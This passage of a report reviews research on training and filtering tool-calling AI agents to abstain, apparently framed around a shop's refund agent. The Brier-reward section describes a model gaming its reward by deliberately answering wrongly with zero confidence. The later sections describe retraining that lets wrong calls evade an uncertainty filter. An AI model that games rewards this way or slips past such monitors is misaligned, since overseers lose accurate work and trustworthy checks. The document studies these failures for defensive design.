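| 3 billion | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 7 billion | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |

The weighting therefore accounts for about 10 of the 29 points the smaller model gained and 18 of the 26 the larger one gained. These figures come from the best of three runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

The gain almost disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities that the 3-billion-parameter model gave to the possible replies. By this measure, accuracy was 34.5% before the weighted training and 35.9% after. Training seems to have changed what the model writes much more than how it ranks the alternatives, so a filter that uses probabilities might not benefit.

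### Training the model to state its confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect of tools on confidence depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, when prompted to use tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools. The table gives its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
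|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

They attribute this to faulty code often producing an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The shop's `look_up_order` is more like a search, because it returns a tidy record for any valid order number, including the wrong one.

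To correct the overconfidence, they rewarded the model for both its answer and its stated confidence *q*. One version uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

```
right answer:  1 − (1 − q)²
wrong answer:  −q²
```

This reward gives a model little incentive to get hard questions right. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and reports *p* as its confidence earns *p*² on average. On a question with a 30% chance of success, it therefore loses only 0.09 by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, although calibration looked excellent.

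Xuan and colleagues' preferred reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5%. The model's stated confidence was unreliable to begin with, but its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. However, the confidence applies to the final answer, so it comes too late to stop a tool call such as a refund.

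### When training makes things worse

Training a model for another purpose can make it abstain less. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before using tools. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when a request needed a tool and the model had none, it hallucinated one 90.2% of the time, up from 34.8%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%.

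Telling the retrained model not to use unlisted tools lowered the rate only to 87.5%. DPO lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. This loss may be avoidable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model, describes how a small amount of DPO reduced hallucinated tool calls while accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. The two results don't directly conflict, because mathematics is a different ability from tool use.

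A more serious problem is that training can make the remaining errors harder for filters to catch. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call with plain GRPO. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty (as the paper's introduction describes this measure) rose from 34.5% to 70.2%.

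The results section defines those two percentages differently, as the overlap between the perplexity scores of right and wrong decisions. (Perplexity is low when a model gives its own output a high probability.) On that definition, if both distributions are scaled to the same size, the best possible rule based on perplexity would correctly sort about 74% of an even mix of right and wrong decisions before training and about 59% after it. Guessing would correctly sort 50%.

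Their remedy, TRUST, multiplies part of the reward by a weight:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/0.1}}$$

Here *m* is the average perplexity of the model's wrong attempts minus that of its right ones. If these averages are 1.4 and 1.2, *c* is 0.88, and if they are swapped, *c* is 0.12. The model therefore gets a larger reward for a good decision when its wrong attempts are more uncertain than its right ones. It isn't obvious why this should separate the scores, since all attempts at one request share the same weight. But with the weight, the overlap returned to 35.3% and accuracy reached 80.8%. Without it, accuracy was back at 72.5%.

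TRUST cut false direct answers to 5.1%, from 24.8% with plain GRPO, but raised hallucinated tool use to 17.8%, from 5.7%. The shop would care more about hallucinated tool use. SAGE-Agent, run on the same model without training, had no hallucinated tool use and an accuracy of 73.4%.

### A filter fitted before retraining

If the shop adds a filter and its supplier later retrains the model in the ordinary way, the retraining may have the effect that Zhou and colleagues measured. More wrong calls would then have low uncertainty and pass under the old threshold. The filter would block fewer calls, so the agent would seem to have improved. A sudden fall in the share of blocked calls is therefore as suspicious as a sudden rise. Changing the threshold won't help if the score no longer ranks calls well.

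The "I don't know" filter usually worked almost as well when Broecker and colleagues moved it from one model to another. But they moved it between separately released models, so their results don't show whether a filter built for one model would still work after that model had this kind of training.

Hidden-state probes may be more fragile. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics and compared its hidden states with the original model's. Similarity, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.9 on mathematics but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. A probe's weights are fitted to the old hidden states, so it would probably need refitting after such training. A new probe would still have some signal to use, since a simple classifier on the retrained model's later layers distinguished correct responses from hallucinated ones with about 64%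 accuracy.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Prompt | Training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed | Not needed for text features; probes need the hidden states |
| Cost to set up | A paragraph of text and some testing | Thousands of examples and many hours on specialised chips | Usually hundreds or thousands of labelled calls |
| Cost of each call | Slightly more text to read | Nothing extra | From almost nothing to several more generations |
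| When the model changes | Test again | Train again | Check on new calls, and probably refit |
| Changing one tool's penalty | Reword the prompt, with an unpredictable effect | Change the reward and retrain | Change one threshold |

The last row matters most to the shop. If the cost of a wrong refund doubles, the shop only has to change one number in a filter with calibrated probabilities. The shop can prompt the agent to be especially careful with refunds, but nobody can say in advance what probability of error the agent will then accept. Training can use any penalty, but the penalty is then fixed in the weights, so changing it means retraining. The larger version of TRUST took 400 hours of chip time to train, which is a lot to repeat when the refund policy changes.

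None of these studies tests a filter together with training to abstain. Broecker and colleagues left their models unchanged, and Zhou and colleagues didn't add a filter to their retrained model. Combining the two might help less than the sum of their separate benefits, because a filter blocks more right calls for each wrong one as errors become rarer. Training cut hallucinated calls from Llama 3.1 from 51% to 15%. If it cut the share of all wrong calls by the same amount, the earlier filter, which catches half of wrong calls and blocks 5% of right ones, would go from blocking about 0.1 right calls for each wrong one to nearly 0.6, even if the remaining mistakes were no harder to detect.

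A team combining the approaches should fit the filter last, on calls from the finished agent. A new prompt also changes which calls the agent proposes, so it requires the same check as a new model.
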